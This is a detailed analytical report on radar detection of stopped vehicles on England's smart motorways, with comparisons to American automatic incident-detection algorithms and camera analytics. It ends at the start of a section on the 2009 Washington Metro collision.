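The radar uses fixed rules rather than a learned model. National Highways, the government-owned company that runs England's motorways, tested it on the M62 and M25 in 2015 and 2016, when the company was called Highways England. By the end of September 2022, it had installed the radar on every existing all lane running motorway.

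### Why detection has to be fast

A stopped car is most dangerous when the road is quiet, because traffic is moving fast and no queue has formed to slow it down. Tyler and colleagues cite the designers' list of hazards, in which removing the hard shoulder raised the risk from off-peak stops in a running lane by 216%. The designers still expected the new layout to be safer overall.

In heavy traffic, a second automatic system offers some protection. Motorway Incident Detection and Automatic Signalling (MIDAS) measures the speed and flow of traffic and lowers the speed limit when it finds a queue. It doesn't help when a car stops at three in the morning, because there is too little traffic for a queue to form. The M25 trial suggested that even on a busy road, MIDAS helped less than its designers had assumed. The congestion behind a stopped vehicle often covered only a short distance and cleared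 quickly, and it would have triggered MIDAS only if the vehicle had stopped close to one of the system's sensors.

Without radar, the control room depends mainly on phone calls. Tyler and colleagues used video and incident logs from another part of the M25 to time breakdowns in live lanes. On average, 17 minutes passed between a vehicle stopping and an operator confirming where it was. With radar, the same steps took about one minute. However, that average covers only alerts that operators investigated and confirmed, not vehicles that the radar missed or alerts that nobody opened. Across all breakdowns, radar would therefore reduce the average delay by less than 16 minutes.

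### From the radar alert to the closed lane

ORR's *First Annual Assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2022) describes how control rooms handle radar alerts. The radar sends an alert to the control room's traffic software, labelled as a stop in a live lane or in an emergency area. For a live lane, the software immediately and automatically displays "Report of obstruction" on message signs before the location. An operator then turns a camera to the spot and classifies the alert. If a vehicle is blocking a lane, the operator closes the lane with a red X, which the software cannot do by itself, and sends a traffic officer.

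MIDAS also withholds radar alerts when traffic slows to 40 mph or below, because every car in a queue would otherwise look like a breakdown. Operators therefore rely on the radar in free-flowing traffic and on MIDAS in queues. If the filter fails, they receive a large number of false alerts.

In the M25 trial, reviewers found 102 stopped vehicles on video that had produced no alert. Such filters accounted for 40 of them. Warning signs were already lit nearby in 25 cases, operators had switched the alerts off in 11, and the radar had registered congestion in four. Switching alerts off for roadworks disabled them in every lane, including those still open to traffic. On the M62, operators sometimes forgot to switch them back on, so the software used on the M25 included a reminder. That software did not show when congestion had suppressed the alerts, so operators could believe the radar was monitoring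 a stretch of road when it was not.

Because the sign is automatic, drivers see a warning within moments of a real stop, even if every operator is busy, but they also see one after a false alert. In 2016, Tyler and colleagues treated automatic speed limits as a long-term ambition, because setting them would require very high confidence that each alert was real. National Highways automated a milder step, displaying a message to be careful without changing the speed limit.

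ORR's *Second annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2023) reports a check of message signs in two control rooms over two days in July 2023. The radar system raised 1,719 alarms, and 97.1% of them changed a sign. About 9% of message signs were out of service at any given time that year, which is one reason the system sets two signs for each alarm.

National Highways estimated in February 2022 that the whole arrangement would cut the risk from a vehicle stopped in a live lane by 51.8% if the radar met its targets. Raising the detection rate from 80% to 85% increased the estimated reduction only to 53.1%, so a slightly better radar adds little by itself if the estimates are roughly right. They come from a model, and ORR found it unclear how National Highways would check the model's assumptions against experience.

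### The trials on the M62 and the M25

The first trial, on the M62, used six radars to cover 2.9 km for three months from July 2015. The M25 trial used 27 radars over 13 km and ran for 57 days between December 2015 and February 2016. It produced 3,346 alerts, and the evaluators could classify 2,925 of them.

| What the alert was for | Alerts | Share of classified alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in an emergency area | 1,596 | 54.6% |
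| Repeat of an earlier alert | 456 | 15.6% |
| Genuine stop in a live lane | 284 | 9.7% |
| Vehicle on a service-area slip road | 238 | 8.1% |
| Roadworks vehicle | 63 | 2.2% |
| Queueing traffic | 36 | 1.2% |
| False alarm | 252 | 8.6% |

The evaluation's summary gives the number of classified alerts as 2,292, which cannot be right because 2,673 alerts were true. The body of the evaluation has the correct total, 2,925. The summary also lists genuine live-lane stops as 9.7% of true alerts, but they were 9.7% of all classified alerts and 10.6% of true ones. Either way, only about five of the 59 daily alerts were for a stop in a live lane.

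Reviewers found nothing on the video to explain 197 of the 252 false alarms. In another 47, the radar had detected a real vehicle but placed it on the wrong side of the motorway. The manufacturer blamed at least some of these errors on radar reflecting off the central barrier. Reflections had been a bigger problem on the M62, where those from roadworks vehicles accounted for 14% of all alerts.

Operators on the M62 nevertheless investigated 87% of their alerts before the system cleared them, even though the alerts were silent. On the M25, operators investigated only 19.7% during the first weeks, when the alerts were also silent. The share rose to 53.4% after the control room turned on an audible alarm on 23 December.

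Staffing is a better explanation for this difference than false alarms, which were proportionally more common on the M62. On the M62, one person per shift had the job of answering radar alerts. On the M25, up to three operators shared that job alongside their other work, and the radar raised about three times as many alerts a day. The effect of the sound also suggests that many M25 operators had not noticed the alerts, rather than disbelieving them. The two trials took place in different control rooms with different software, so they can't show how much each factor contributed.

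The silent and audible periods on the M25 add up to 3,562 alerts, 216 more than the trial's total, and the evaluation does not explain the surplus. In a sample of 1,492 events, operators had classified only 36.1% before the radar cleared them, so the number of alerts investigated does not show how many were fully dealt with. M62 operators answered more alerts than M25 operators but took longer over each one, averaging 64 seconds against 50. The evaluators attributed the difference in time to the other duties of the M25 staff, but those duties should have made the M25 times longer.

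Operators thought the M25 radar detected between 40% and 70% of stopped vehicles, which was a reasonable description of what they experienced. Tyler and colleagues considered this far too low because their own figure was 86.4%, but that figure does not count excused misses as misses. Counting them lowers the figure to 65%, which is within the operators' range.

Tyler and colleagues suggested another reason for the operators' low opinion. If a vehicle stopped only briefly, an operator who turned a camera to the spot would see an empty lane, so a correct alert would look false. Even a radar with few false alarms could therefore lose operators' trust. Showing them a recording of the moment of the alert might solve this problem.

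The evaluators calculated that ignoring emergency areas, service areas and slip roads, and waiting 30 seconds instead of 12, would have cut the alerts from 59 to 25 a day. They warned that control rooms could not respond promptly to every alert if the radar spread to more motorways without more staff or changes to the system.

### What the regulator found in 2022

National Highways finished installing the radar six months early. ORR observed that this pace had left the company little opportunity to apply lessons along the way. The company tested the radar on 17 stretches of motorway by comparing 24 hours of alerts from each with camera footage. Nationally, the radar detected 67.5% of stopped vehicles, against a target of at least 80%, and 74.8% of its alerts counted as false, against a limit of 15%. Detection took 47.6 seconds on average, against a limit of 20.

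No region met the target for detection or for false alerts, and only the North West met the target for speed. The Midlands had the worst results, with 59.6% detection and 83.5% false alerts. ORR used the low end of the range where some events could not be verified, so the true detection rates may have been somewhat higher.

National Highways said the test's counting method made the share of false alerts look worse than it was. The test counted an alert as false if there was no stopped vehicle or if the stopped vehicle needed no action. The second group included vehicles that had since driven on and vehicles standing in a queue. The 74.8% therefore combined false alarms with nuisance alerts, both of which an operator has to check. Without a separate count for each, nobody can tell how often the radar was wrong.

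Operators also missed their target of classifying 95% of alerts within 90 seconds. Between April and August 2022, the monthly share classified in time was between 66.6% and 70.2%. National Highways partly blamed "mirroring", its name for short bursts that could generate hundreds of alerts and overwhelm staff. The name suggests reflections like those on the M62. An operator could fall behind during a burst even if they still trusted the radar.

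The cameras for checking alerts had problems too. Operators in the West Midlands control room had two camera systems on their desks, and the newer one was slow to turn and zoom. They also complained about how long camera repairs took. In Yorkshire and the North East, only 84.4% of cameras on these motorways were available in August 2022.

ORR warned that so many false alerts could reduce operators' confidence and eventually lead them to miss real ones. The warning is sensible, but the regional figures do not show this effect.

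| Region | Alerts counted as false in the test | Alerts classified within 90 seconds, August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| South East | 63.8% | 66.0% |
| East | 67.2% | 71.1% |
| Yorkshire and North East | 70.2% | 69.0% |
| North West | 71.1% | 72.0% |
| Midlands | 83.5% | 73.0% |

Operators were fastest in the Midlands, which had the largest share of false alerts, and slowest in the South East, which had the smallest. This is the opposite of what would be expected if false alerts made operators slower. It may be because an empty lane is quicker to classify than a real breakdown. Five regions are too few to show how false alerts affect speed, particularly as the shares of false alerts come from single days of testing. The figures also measure only speed, so an operator who dismissed alerts carelessly would score well.

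ORR described slow classification as less critical than the radar's own faults, saying it did not directly affect the safety benefit. That is true of the first warning, which appears without operator action, but harder to accept for the lane closure. Until an operator has checked the camera and set the red X, drivers have only a general message about an obstruction, and the stopped car's lane remains open.

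### The software fix and the new test

National Highways responded with software changes that improved the radar's performance and filtered out multiple alerts from vehicles stopped in queues. The company first tried the changes on parts of the M20, M1 and M6, and finished installing them elsewhere by 14 June 2023. On the three pilot schemes, ORR reported detection rates of 91% to 97% and average detection times under 10 seconds, with 1% to 10% of alerts being false.

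The company had changed its testing method at the same time. In *Performance of stopped vehicle detection systems on smart motorways*, a letter to National Highways, ORR's chief executive welcomed the results but urged caution because the method had changed and the results came from only three sites (Larkinson, 2023). The first national results under the new method followed in December 2023.

| | Target | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
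|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | at least 80% | 67.5% | 89% | 86% | 85% |
| False discovery rate | under 15% | 74.8% | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| Average seconds to detect | 20 at most | 47.6 | 12.2 | 12.9 | 16.2 |
| Schemes tested | – | 17 | 21 | 12 | 25 |
| Test method | – | old | new | new | new |

The new method excluded alerts from outside the radar's intended coverage area, such as short stretches of remaining hard shoulder. It also excluded every "unverified" alert, meaning one where the recorded video did not show the whole event. ORR counted 3,286 of these among 3,850 alerts, or 85%, which Highways Magazine reported under the headline *Stopped vehicle detection hits target but 85% of testing data unusable*.

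Most alerts were unverified because the camera had been pointing the wrong way. An operator who receives an alert turns the camera, so the recording often starts after the vehicle has stopped. If the camera then shows a stopped car, the radar was almost certainly right, but nobody can tell how quickly it reacted. If the camera shows an empty road, the alert may have been false, or the driver may have left, as over half of the verified stops on the M20 lasted less than 135 seconds. National Highways excluded both cases because counting the cars as successes while ignoring the empty roads would have biased the results in the radar's favour.

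This rule is fair for measuring detection, but it makes the false discovery rate hard to interpret. The new test counts a false alert only if the camera already had the place in view, so it excludes false alerts that lead an operator to turn the camera to an empty road. The 6% may still be accurate for the whole network, but only if the radar makes false alerts equally often inside and outside the cameras' view.

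The number of excluded alerts is uncertain. The figure of 3,286 equals the total of 3,850 alerts minus the 564 stopped vehicles in the test, but the radar missed 62 of those vehicles, and a missed vehicle produces no alert to subtract. The false discovery rate came from a different and larger set of 1,299 alarms. If these were all among the 3,850, the test would have excluded about two-thirds of the alerts instead of 85%, which is still a large gap in the evidence.

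ORR asked National Highways to prove that the software upgrade, not the new calculation method, had improved the radar's results. The company applied both the old and new methods to data from the three pilot schemes before and after the upgrade. Detection, speed and the share of alerts that were false all improved under either method. ORR's staff also visited a control room and saw far fewer false alerts than on a similar visit the year before. The software therefore made a real difference, but how much of the national fall in the false share from 74.8% to 6% it explains is unknown, because the company did not repeat the comparison on the other schemes.

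Later work supports the detection rate more than the false discovery rate. According to ORR's *Annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network*, published in 2025, National Highways re-examined unverified events from five of the schemes tested in 2023 and all 12 tested in 2024, and found detection rates similar to those for verified events. An independent review also judged the method statistically meaningful for the main measures, but suggested longer tests on roads where few vehicles stop.

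A second concern was that most of the test vehicles had stopped in emergency areas, where they are in less danger. Only 112 of the 564 were in live lanes. The detection rate was 89% in both places, so including vehicles in emergency areas had not inflated the overall rate.

### The results for 2025

In 2024, National Highways switched off much of the radar while it built 151 more emergency areas, so it could test only 12 schemes. It tested 25 the following year. ORR's *Fourth annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network*, published in March 2026, reports that the radar detected 786 of 926 stopped vehicles nationally (85%). It detected 88% of those 786 within 20 seconds. The detection rate, the average detection time of 16.2 seconds and the false-alert rate of 5% all meet their targets.

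Individual roads did less well. Each of the 25 schemes was measured on detection, false alerts and speed, and 13 of the 75 results missed their target: six for detection, two for false alerts and five for speed. On the M1 between junctions 28 and 30, the radar missed its detection and speed targets, detecting 76% of stopped vehicles and taking an average of 25.1 seconds. The radar on part of the M1 between junctions 13 and 16 also detected 76%, its third year in a row below 80%. National Highways attributed the two earlier failures there to separate equipment faults, since repaired.

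Detection was also too low on the M56 between junctions 6 and 8, at 76%, and on the M20 between junctions 3 and 5, at 77%. The M20 result is disappointing because it was one of the three pilot schemes, which all had detection rates above 90% in 2023. On the M6 between junctions 13 and 15, 19% of alerts were false.

These samples are small. On the M1 between junctions 13 and 16, the radar detected 22 of 29 vehicles, which is compatible with a long-run detection rate from about 58% to 88%. One bad year on one road is therefore weak evidence of a problem, but three in a row deserve attention. ORR considered all the results that missed their targets to be close to them. That is hard to reconcile with the M1 between junctions 32 and 35a, where detection took 47.5 seconds on average. The radar found 10 of 13 vehicles within 20 seconds, so the other three must have taken more than two minutes on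 average to detect.

On the 19 schemes for which ORR gives detailed counts, 2,092 of 3,129 alerts (about two-thirds) remained unverified. National Highways is investigating whether software that analyses camera footage could allow tests longer than 24 hours. ORR describes this software, unlike the radar, as artificial intelligence. So far the company has used it to check the radar, not to alert operators.

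### Whether operator response recovered

No published figure seems to show that it did. ORR's 2022 assessment gives the share of alerts that operators classified within 90 seconds, which rose slightly from 67.7% in April 2022 to 70.2% in August, despite a fall to 66.6% in July. That is the only trend available, because the later assessments concentrate on the radar, the signs, the cameras and how quickly traffic officers arrive.

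Traffic officers' average time to reach a vehicle in a live lane, on stretches where emergency areas were more than a mile apart, fell from 11 minutes 6 seconds in April 2022 to 9 minutes 49 seconds that September. By December 2025 the average attendance time was 8 minutes 38 seconds. But National Highways had also added patrol vehicles, changed where they waited and started sending officers out alone, so attendance times could have fallen even if operators took as long as before to check an alert.

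On a 2023 visit, the Office of Rail and Road saw operators turn cameras to stopped vehicles, typically within a few seconds of an alert. These response times are encouraging, but staff may work more attentively when their regulator is in the room. The visitors also timed only the alerts they watched, so their observations don't show how many others were left waiting.

The workload may still have been heavy after the software fix. In the sign check of July 2023, the West Midlands control room had 760 alarms in one day, or about one every two minutes. At the M25 trial's average of 50 seconds, checking them all would take more than ten hours. The workload was probably lower than that, because the system can raise several alarms for one location and show the operator only one. The same room had 272 alarms on the other day of the check, so it would need enough staff to handle nearly three times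 as many alarms on some days as on others.

Fewer false alerts have probably improved operators' response at least somewhat, but the M25 trial is a reason not to assume so. Only 8.6% of classified alerts in that trial were false alarms, yet almost half of all alerts cleared before operators had investigated them. National Highways took its 2022 response times from routine monitoring, not from the test it later changed, so an up-to-date figure could be compared directly with the old one.

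## Automatic incident detection in American traffic control rooms

American road agencies were trying to automate incident detection by the 1970s, long before they had radar or software that could pick out a stopped car. Their main sensor was the inductive loop, a coil of wire under the road surface that registers passing vehicles. A loop cannot distinguish a crashed car from any other, so engineers wrote algorithms to infer a crash from its effect on the surrounding traffic. Some later versions used neural networks, a form of machine learning, but the best-known ones apply fixed thresholds.

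### Inferring a crash from the traffic around it

The usual measurement is occupancy, the percentage of time that a vehicle is over a detector loop. When a crash blocks a lane, traffic queues behind it and occupancy rises at the next detector station upstream. Fewer vehicles get past the crash, so occupancy falls at the next station downstream. The California algorithms, the most widely known of this type, test for that combination. The basic version raises an alarm if all three of these figures exceed their thresholds: the difference in occupancy between the two stations, that difference as a share of the upstream occupancy, and the recent percentage fall in downstream occupancy.

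Suppose occupancy is 15% at both stations before a crash, then rises to 40% upstream and falls to 9% downstream. The difference between the stations is now 31 percentage points, or 78% of the upstream figure, and downstream occupancy has fallen by 40%. Changes this large would probably set off an alarm.

Ordinary traffic can produce the same pattern. In heavy traffic, waves of braking travel backwards along the road, and a wave can slow the cars at one station while those at the next are moving freely. Where the road narrows, a queue may form before the narrow section every rush hour, with clear road beyond it. A crash on a quiet road may produce no pattern, because the remaining lanes can carry all the traffic. England's queue-detection system has the same weakness at night.

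Engineers added tests to deal with these problems. According to Parkany and Xie, California No. 8 has 21 tests, some designed to recognise waves of braking. Other versions raise an alarm only if the pattern persists, which reduces false alarms but delays true ones. The McMaster algorithm, which Toronto used, first checks whether traffic at a station is congested, using the relationship between occupancy and the number of vehicles passing. It then checks the next station downstream to identify the cause.

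### How a tiny rate becomes thousands of alarms

Developers usually reported false alarms as a share of all the decisions an algorithm made. Suppose a city has 1,000 detector stations and the software judges each one every 30 seconds. That is 2,880 decisions per station per day, or 2.88 million in total. Even a false alarm rate of 0.1% would give the control room 2,880 false alarms a day, or one every 30 seconds. If there were 50 real incidents a day and the algorithm found every one, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be true.

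The table applies the same arithmetic to some of the best published results, which Parkany and Xie take from a 1993 review by the engineer Kevin Balke.

| Algorithm | Detection rate | Average minutes to detect | False alarms per decision | False alarms a day at 1,000 stations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic California | 82% | 0.85 | 1.73% | 49,800 |
| California No. 7 | 67% | 2.91 | 0.134% | 3,860 |
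| California No. 8 | 68% | 3.04 | 0.177% | 5,100 |
| McMaster | 68% | 2.2 | 0.0018% | 52 |

California algorithm No. 7 produces over 90% fewer false alarms than the basic version, but its detection rate is 15 percentage points lower and it takes two minutes longer to detect an incident. The control room would still receive almost three false alarms a minute. Only the McMaster algorithm's rate, about two an hour, looks manageable. However, a 1991 review reports a false alarm rate of 0.04% for the same algorithm, with 100% detection, which would mean about 1,150 false alarms a day. Results varied greatly with the road and the test data, so good published figures did not reliably predict how an algorithm would perform in a control room.

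### Why control rooms lost interest

Balke also visited seven traffic control centres in North America. Four (Los Angeles, Northern Virginia, Chicago and Toronto) were running a detection algorithm, while Seattle, Long Island and Minneapolis had stopped. Even at the four, operators did not depend on the algorithm much and usually learned of incidents from radio reports or cameras. Staff at the three centres that had stopped most often blamed the false alarms on poor calibration, meaning that the thresholds did not suit the local traffic. They could not easily correct this, because proper calibration seemed to require an incident in every detection zone, which could take years where crashes are rare.

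Parkany and Xie surveyed control rooms in 2001 and received 24 usable replies. Half of the respondents were dissatisfied with their sensors or detection systems. Some had dropped an algorithm because of its false alarms and long delays and gone back to cameras and witness reports. The algorithms worked mainly for major incidents or those very close to a sensor, and someone had generally reported these by other means first. Even a correct alarm is of little use to an operator who has already taken a phone call about the crash.

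Williams and Guin (2007), in *Traffic Management Center Use of Incident Detection Algorithms*, asked professionals across the United States who made or influenced decisions about control-room technology whether automatic detection was needed. Seventy per cent considered their current ways of finding incidents insufficient, and another 20% expected them to become so. Yet few control rooms used the algorithms. Guin, Hunter and colleagues (2020) returned to the survey in *Detection Technology Testbed on I-475*, a study for Georgia's transport department, and attributed the industry's lukewarm response mainly to false alarms. They added that the algorithms could not distinguish a crash from less serious events such as slow traffic.

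The managers therefore seem to have wanted better detection but did not think the algorithms provided it. Their answers are opinions about the technology and do not measure how operators responded to alarms. Switching off a poor detector also does not show that the operators had alarm fatigue.

### What San Antonio's alarms found

In the 2001 survey, the respondent from TransGuide, the control centre for freeways in San Antonio, Texas, gave its detection rate as 95% to 98% but acknowledged many false alarms. In *Incident Detection Optimization and Data Quality Control*, Quiroga, Hamad and Park (2005) compared 792 days of alarms with the centre's own incident records and calculated a detection rate of only 19.6%.

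TransGuide used a simpler fixed rule than the California algorithms. It judged each location separately and raised an alarm when the average speed over two minutes fell below 25 mph, and a major alarm when it fell below 20 mph. On most ramps, where the detectors could not measure speed, the rule used occupancy instead. The designers chose fast detection over fewer false alarms because operators could check each alarm on camera. Experiments in the Georgia Tech simulator supported a similar choice, provided that operators could dismiss false alarms easily.

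A manager received every alarm and assigned it to an operator, whose screen then showed the view from a nearby camera. After confirming the incident, the operator could choose a prepared set of messages, called a scenario, for the road signs. The researchers used the archive of these scenarios as their record of real incidents. It listed 19,553 crashes, stalled vehicles and pieces of debris.

| | Number |
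|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 19,553 |
| Incidents with a matching alarm | 3,828 (19.6%) |
| Alarms | 202,690 |
| Alarms with a matching incident | 4,651 (2.3%) |
| Alarms with no matching incident | 198,039 (97.7%) |

The false alarm rate was only about 0.004% per decision, close to the bottom of the published range and 25 times lower than in the 1,000-station example. At that rate, the control room received an average of ten unmatched alarms an hour, and 17 an hour during the day.

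The 97.7% figure overstates the share of false alarms. Many of the alarms it includes came from ordinary congestion, when traffic really had slowed below 25 mph. The study counted these alarms as false because its incident records covered only crashes, stalled vehicles and debris. They were nuisance alerts if the operator needed to do nothing, but some may have been useful, because TransGuide also displayed warnings about congestion.

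The detection rate is also uncertain. An incident counted as detected if an alarm occurred on the same or a neighbouring section of road within ten minutes before or after the operator put up the messages. Some of those alarms must have come too late to help, and others probably matched by coincidence, since lengthening the time window kept producing more matches. Both problems inflate the detection rate.

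A third problem makes the detection rate look too low. TransGuide's software raised no new alarm for a section of road until an operator had closed the previous one. Experienced operators knew where congestion set off alarms each day. They prepared the messages in advance, shrank the alarm to an icon and left it open until traffic sped up, because closing it sooner would have triggered another. If a crash then occurred in the queue, the software raised no alarm and the crash could count as a miss. Leaving alarms open was a sensible way for operators to control their workload, but it disabled the detector on the sections where traffic was already slow.

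Even with these uncertainties, the measured rate is so far below 95% that the survey answer can't have described all incidents. Restricting the comparison to major accidents raised the rate only to 27.2%, so the gap wouldn't be fully explained even if the answer described only the most serious incidents.

Quiroga and colleagues used one incident to show how much detection depended on the alarm threshold. At about 5:23 one afternoon, an incident slowed traffic from around 50 mph to 26 mph, just above the 25 mph needed to trigger an alarm. Operators discovered the incident without the software and put up messages at 5:31:48.

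| Threshold | What the software would have done |
|---|---|
| 25 mph | No alarm |
| 30 mph | Alarm at 5:33:22, after the operators' response |
| 35 mph | Alarm at 5:25:21 |
| 40 mph | Alarm at 5:24:33 |
| 45 mph | At least one false alarm, at 5:07:44 |

A 40 mph threshold would have worked well for this incident, but it would produce daily nuisance alerts on a road that slows to 35 mph every evening. The software allowed different thresholds for different times and days, but staff rarely changed them, partly because they had no established procedure for learning from the archived data.

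The study describes how operators handled alarms but does not measure how quickly they responded or how many alarms they ignored. It therefore cannot show whether years of unmatched alarms made operators less responsive.

### Video analytics in Houston

Software that analyses video can detect a stopped vehicle directly, without waiting for a queue to form. Many American control rooms already had cameras along their freeways, so adding software seemed likely to be cheaper than installing new sensors. But those cameras were installed for operators, who turn and zoom them to look at incidents, and the software works best when the camera stays still.

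Stevens, Voigt and Manak (2016) of the Texas A&M Transportation Institute tested a commercial system on 24 movable cameras in Houston for 12 weeks. The system raised 974 stopped-vehicle alerts, or about 12 a day. Its precision was 76%, but only 56% of the alerts were relevant to the control room. Another 20% were correct but of no operational interest, and the remaining 24% were false.

That is much higher than San Antonio's 2.3%, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The Houston evaluators judged whether each alert showed a stopped vehicle, while the San Antonio researchers looked for a matching incident record. Many of the alerts counted as correct in Houston might not have matched an incident record.

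The Houston system also detected only 14% of the events that staff observed manually. For 34 incidents that also appeared in the regional incident management system, the software was seven minutes faster on average. That gain is valuable for a vehicle in a live lane, but there were fewer than three such incidents a week over the 12 weeks.

The evaluators considered fixed cameras and stable viewing positions essential. Their results describe the software's performance and do not show whether operators responded sooner or began watching the cameras less.

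### Ten thousand alarms on Georgia's I-475

Guin and colleagues studied a denser camera system, with 186 cameras along almost 16 miles of I-475, a freeway near Macon, Georgia. The software analysed the video and applied fixed rules to the results. By default, it reported a stopped vehicle after 30 seconds, and slow traffic if speeds stayed below 25 mph for 30 seconds. It also raised alarms for congestion, pedestrians and wrong-way vehicles.

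The system raised 10,125 alarms in 91 days in the summer of 2018, an average of 111 a day, or about 4.4 per kilometre. This was almost the same rate as the radar in the M25 trial. The researchers reviewed the images and video clips and confirmed 87.8% of the alarms. Another 12.1% were unverifiable because the researchers saw no incident in the clip but could not rule one out, since a vehicle might have moved out of view. Some alarms were clearly false. Moving leaves set off one, and a shift in a camera's position could make normal traffic appear to be going the wrong way.

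The main difficulty was the number of correct alarms about minor events. Vehicles stopped on the shoulder accounted for 77.4% of all alarms. Over the same period, the state's incident log, which draws on operators, road patrols and callers, contained only 104 incidents on this road, including 12 crashes. The software raised about 97 alarms for every logged incident. It had no separate category for crashes. Guin and colleagues could not calculate a detection rate because they had no independent way to find the incidents that the software missed.

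They tried to solve the problem with a second layer of software. When a crash blocks traffic, the queue grows backwards past one camera after another and sets off a series of alarms. A driver who stops on the shoulder to make a phone call usually sets off only one. The researchers therefore used a machine-learning method called clustering, which groups alarms that are close together in both time and place. Each version of the filter had three settings:

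- the maximum time between neighbouring alarms, from 1 to 10 minutes
- the maximum distance between them, from 0.2 to 2 miles
- the minimum number of alarms in a cluster, from 1 to 10

To judge the 1,000 possible combinations, the researchers charted the alarms and picked out by eye 12 important clusters on the northbound side. Four matched crashes in the state's log, one matched a stalled vehicle and one matched an animal on the road. The other six were not in the log, but the researchers thought an operator would want to see them.

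No combination was best at everything. The versions that raised few unimportant alerts tended to be slow, and the fast ones raised more. Guin and colleagues therefore ran many versions together and gave each a confidence value. A version earned a higher value by finding more of the important clusters and raising fewer unimportant ones. Every minute, the software examined the previous hour of alarms and calculated an impact index:

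impact index = total confidence of the versions that detect a cluster ÷ total confidence of all versions

Suppose three versions have confidence values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. If the first two detect a cluster and the third does not, the index is 1.5 ÷ 2.0, or 0.75. The researchers proposed alerting the operator when the index exceeded 0.5. In their final design, 766 versions contributed to the index.

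In the reported results, the filter would have reduced the 10,125 alarms to eight, a cut of 99.9%. Seven of the eight were for important clusters and one was for an unimportant cluster. There were 12 important clusters, but the filter had split two of them in half, making 14. The seven alerts were for those it found within ten minutes of the first alarm. The other seven would have reached the operator later or not at all.

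The comparison also seems to set eight northbound alerts against alarms from both sides, though correcting this would hardly change the percentage. More seriously, the researchers chose and tested the settings on the same 91 days, so the filter would probably do worse on new data. I-475 also has little regular congestion, and on a busier road the daily queues could form clusters of their own.

The filter selects incidents by their effect on traffic, not by how dangerous they are. Every version in the final design needed at least two alarms to form a cluster, so the filter would discard a single alarm set off by a car stopped in a live lane on an empty road at night. Yet Guin and colleagues argue that automatic detection is still worthwhile partly because quiet roads have few drivers to report an incident. The filter is therefore poorly suited to one of the situations where automatic detection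 is especially useful. It could also discard an isolated alarm about a wrong-way driver, though the researchers accept that a control room might handle those alarms separately.

A clustering filter cannot recover crashes that the detector did not detect, and only about half of the 12 logged crashes had a cluster nearby. The researchers could not tell whether the software had missed the others or the cameras had not covered them.

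The researchers ran the filter on archived alarms, so no operator worked with it. The study shows how many alarms a control room might avoid, but not whether operators would respond better to the remaining ones.

### Competition from drivers' phones

Automatic detection also competes with reports from drivers. Guin and colleagues compared Georgia's accident log for February to April 2018 with reports in Waze, a navigation app that lets users report hazards. They found a Waze match for 2,475 of the 5,923 logged accidents, or 42%. Waze had the earlier report in 58% of those cases, usually by 5 to 15 minutes.

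However, only 3% of Waze's 78,735 accident reports over the same period matched an accident in the state's log. Many of the others may have been duplicates or reports of accidents on smaller roads that the state did not monitor. Combining an app with camera detection could help confirm alerts, but it would also give the control room many more reports to sort.

### AI cameras in Florida in 2025

A more recent test suggests that newer computer vision has not solved the problem of false alerts on ordinary traffic cameras. In early 2025, researchers ran three commercial AI systems on six movable cameras in Broward County, Florida. The systems tracked vehicles in the video and raised an alert when one stood still for longer than a preset time. The suppliers said their products could detect incidents in real time with existing cameras, though fixed cameras would give better results. The suppliers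 drew the detection zones and chose the settings themselves, so unsuitable settings chosen by a customer can't explain a poor result.

The researchers checked the alerts against recorded images and counted an alert as false if they could not confirm it. They included only alerts issued while the camera was in its normal position.

| Stopped-vehicle alerts | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
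| All alerts | 352 | 978 | 308 |
| Alerts with the camera in its normal position | 163 | 341 | 84 |
| Share of those that were false | 34% | 54% | 68% |
| Share false in peak hours | 44% | 59% | 81% |
| Share false at other times | 29% | 56% | 41% |

About half of the three systems' alerts in the test were false. System 2 found the most real incidents, with 157 correct alerts, but also raised the most false alerts. System 3 raised the fewest alerts, and most of them were false, although all 29 of its pedestrian alerts were correct.

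The main causes of the false alerts included stop-and-go traffic, glare, shadows, road signs and construction barrels. One camera accounted for more than a third of System 2's false alerts, and 42 of the system's 45 alerts in rain were false. In a statistical analysis, the odds of an alert being false were about 100 times as high in the traffic lanes as elsewhere, such as on the shoulder. This is a problem because alerts about traffic lanes most need a quick response.

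The published shares probably understate the burden on a control room because they exclude the nearly two-thirds of stopped-vehicle alerts that came while the camera was away from its normal position. Many of these alerts were false, or occurred because an operator had zoomed in on an incident that staff already knew about. Suppressing alerts whenever a camera moves would remove them, but the detector would then report nothing while an operator was using the camera.

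Coverage was limited even when the cameras stayed still. Each detection zone was between 200 and 700 feet long, while cameras on urban freeways are typically about a mile apart. One zone per camera would therefore cover only about 4% to 13% of the road. The researchers suggested using the systems at places with many incidents instead of along a whole freeway.

Most of the correct alerts concerned vehicles on the shoulder or in roadworks, and only a few were for a blocked lane. At most about a quarter of the correct stopped-vehicle alerts matched an incident in the state's database. The software therefore found events that staff had not logged, but staff may not have needed to know about them. The test did not establish how many incidents the systems missed.

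For incidents that matched the control room's own entries, the alert typically came about two to twelve minutes before the entry, depending on the system. These comparisons involved only 3 to 13 incidents per system, and the lead was statistically significant only for System 2. An operator may also know about a minor breakdown for some time before logging it. Compared with Waze reports, alerts typically came about a minute before or after.

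The test did not measure how operators responded to the alerts, which the systems sent by email.

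## Track-circuit alarms before the 2009 Washington Metro collision

On the Washington Metro in 2009, the equipment that detected trains also set the speed of the trains behind them, whereas a road system that detects stopped vehicles can only warn drivers. At about 4:58 p.m. on 22 June that year, near Fort Totten station, a train ran into the back of another that the equipment had failed to detect. Nine people died, including the driver of the moving train, and emergency services took 52 to hospital.

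The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described two automated systems in *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010). Both used fixed rules and no machine learning. The train control system detected trains and set their speeds. Separate software in the control centre checked those detections for implausible patterns and raised about 8,000 alarms a week. Despite the number of alarms, the evidence points mainly to causes other than alarm fatigue.

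### How the track circuit lost a train

The Metro had about 3,000 track circuits, each showing whether a train was on one block of track. A transmitter sends an electrical signal into the rails at one end of the block, and a receiver picks it up at the other. If the signal is strong enough, it holds a relay up and the block shows as vacant. When a train enters, its wheels and axles divert the signal, the relay drops and the block shows as occupied.

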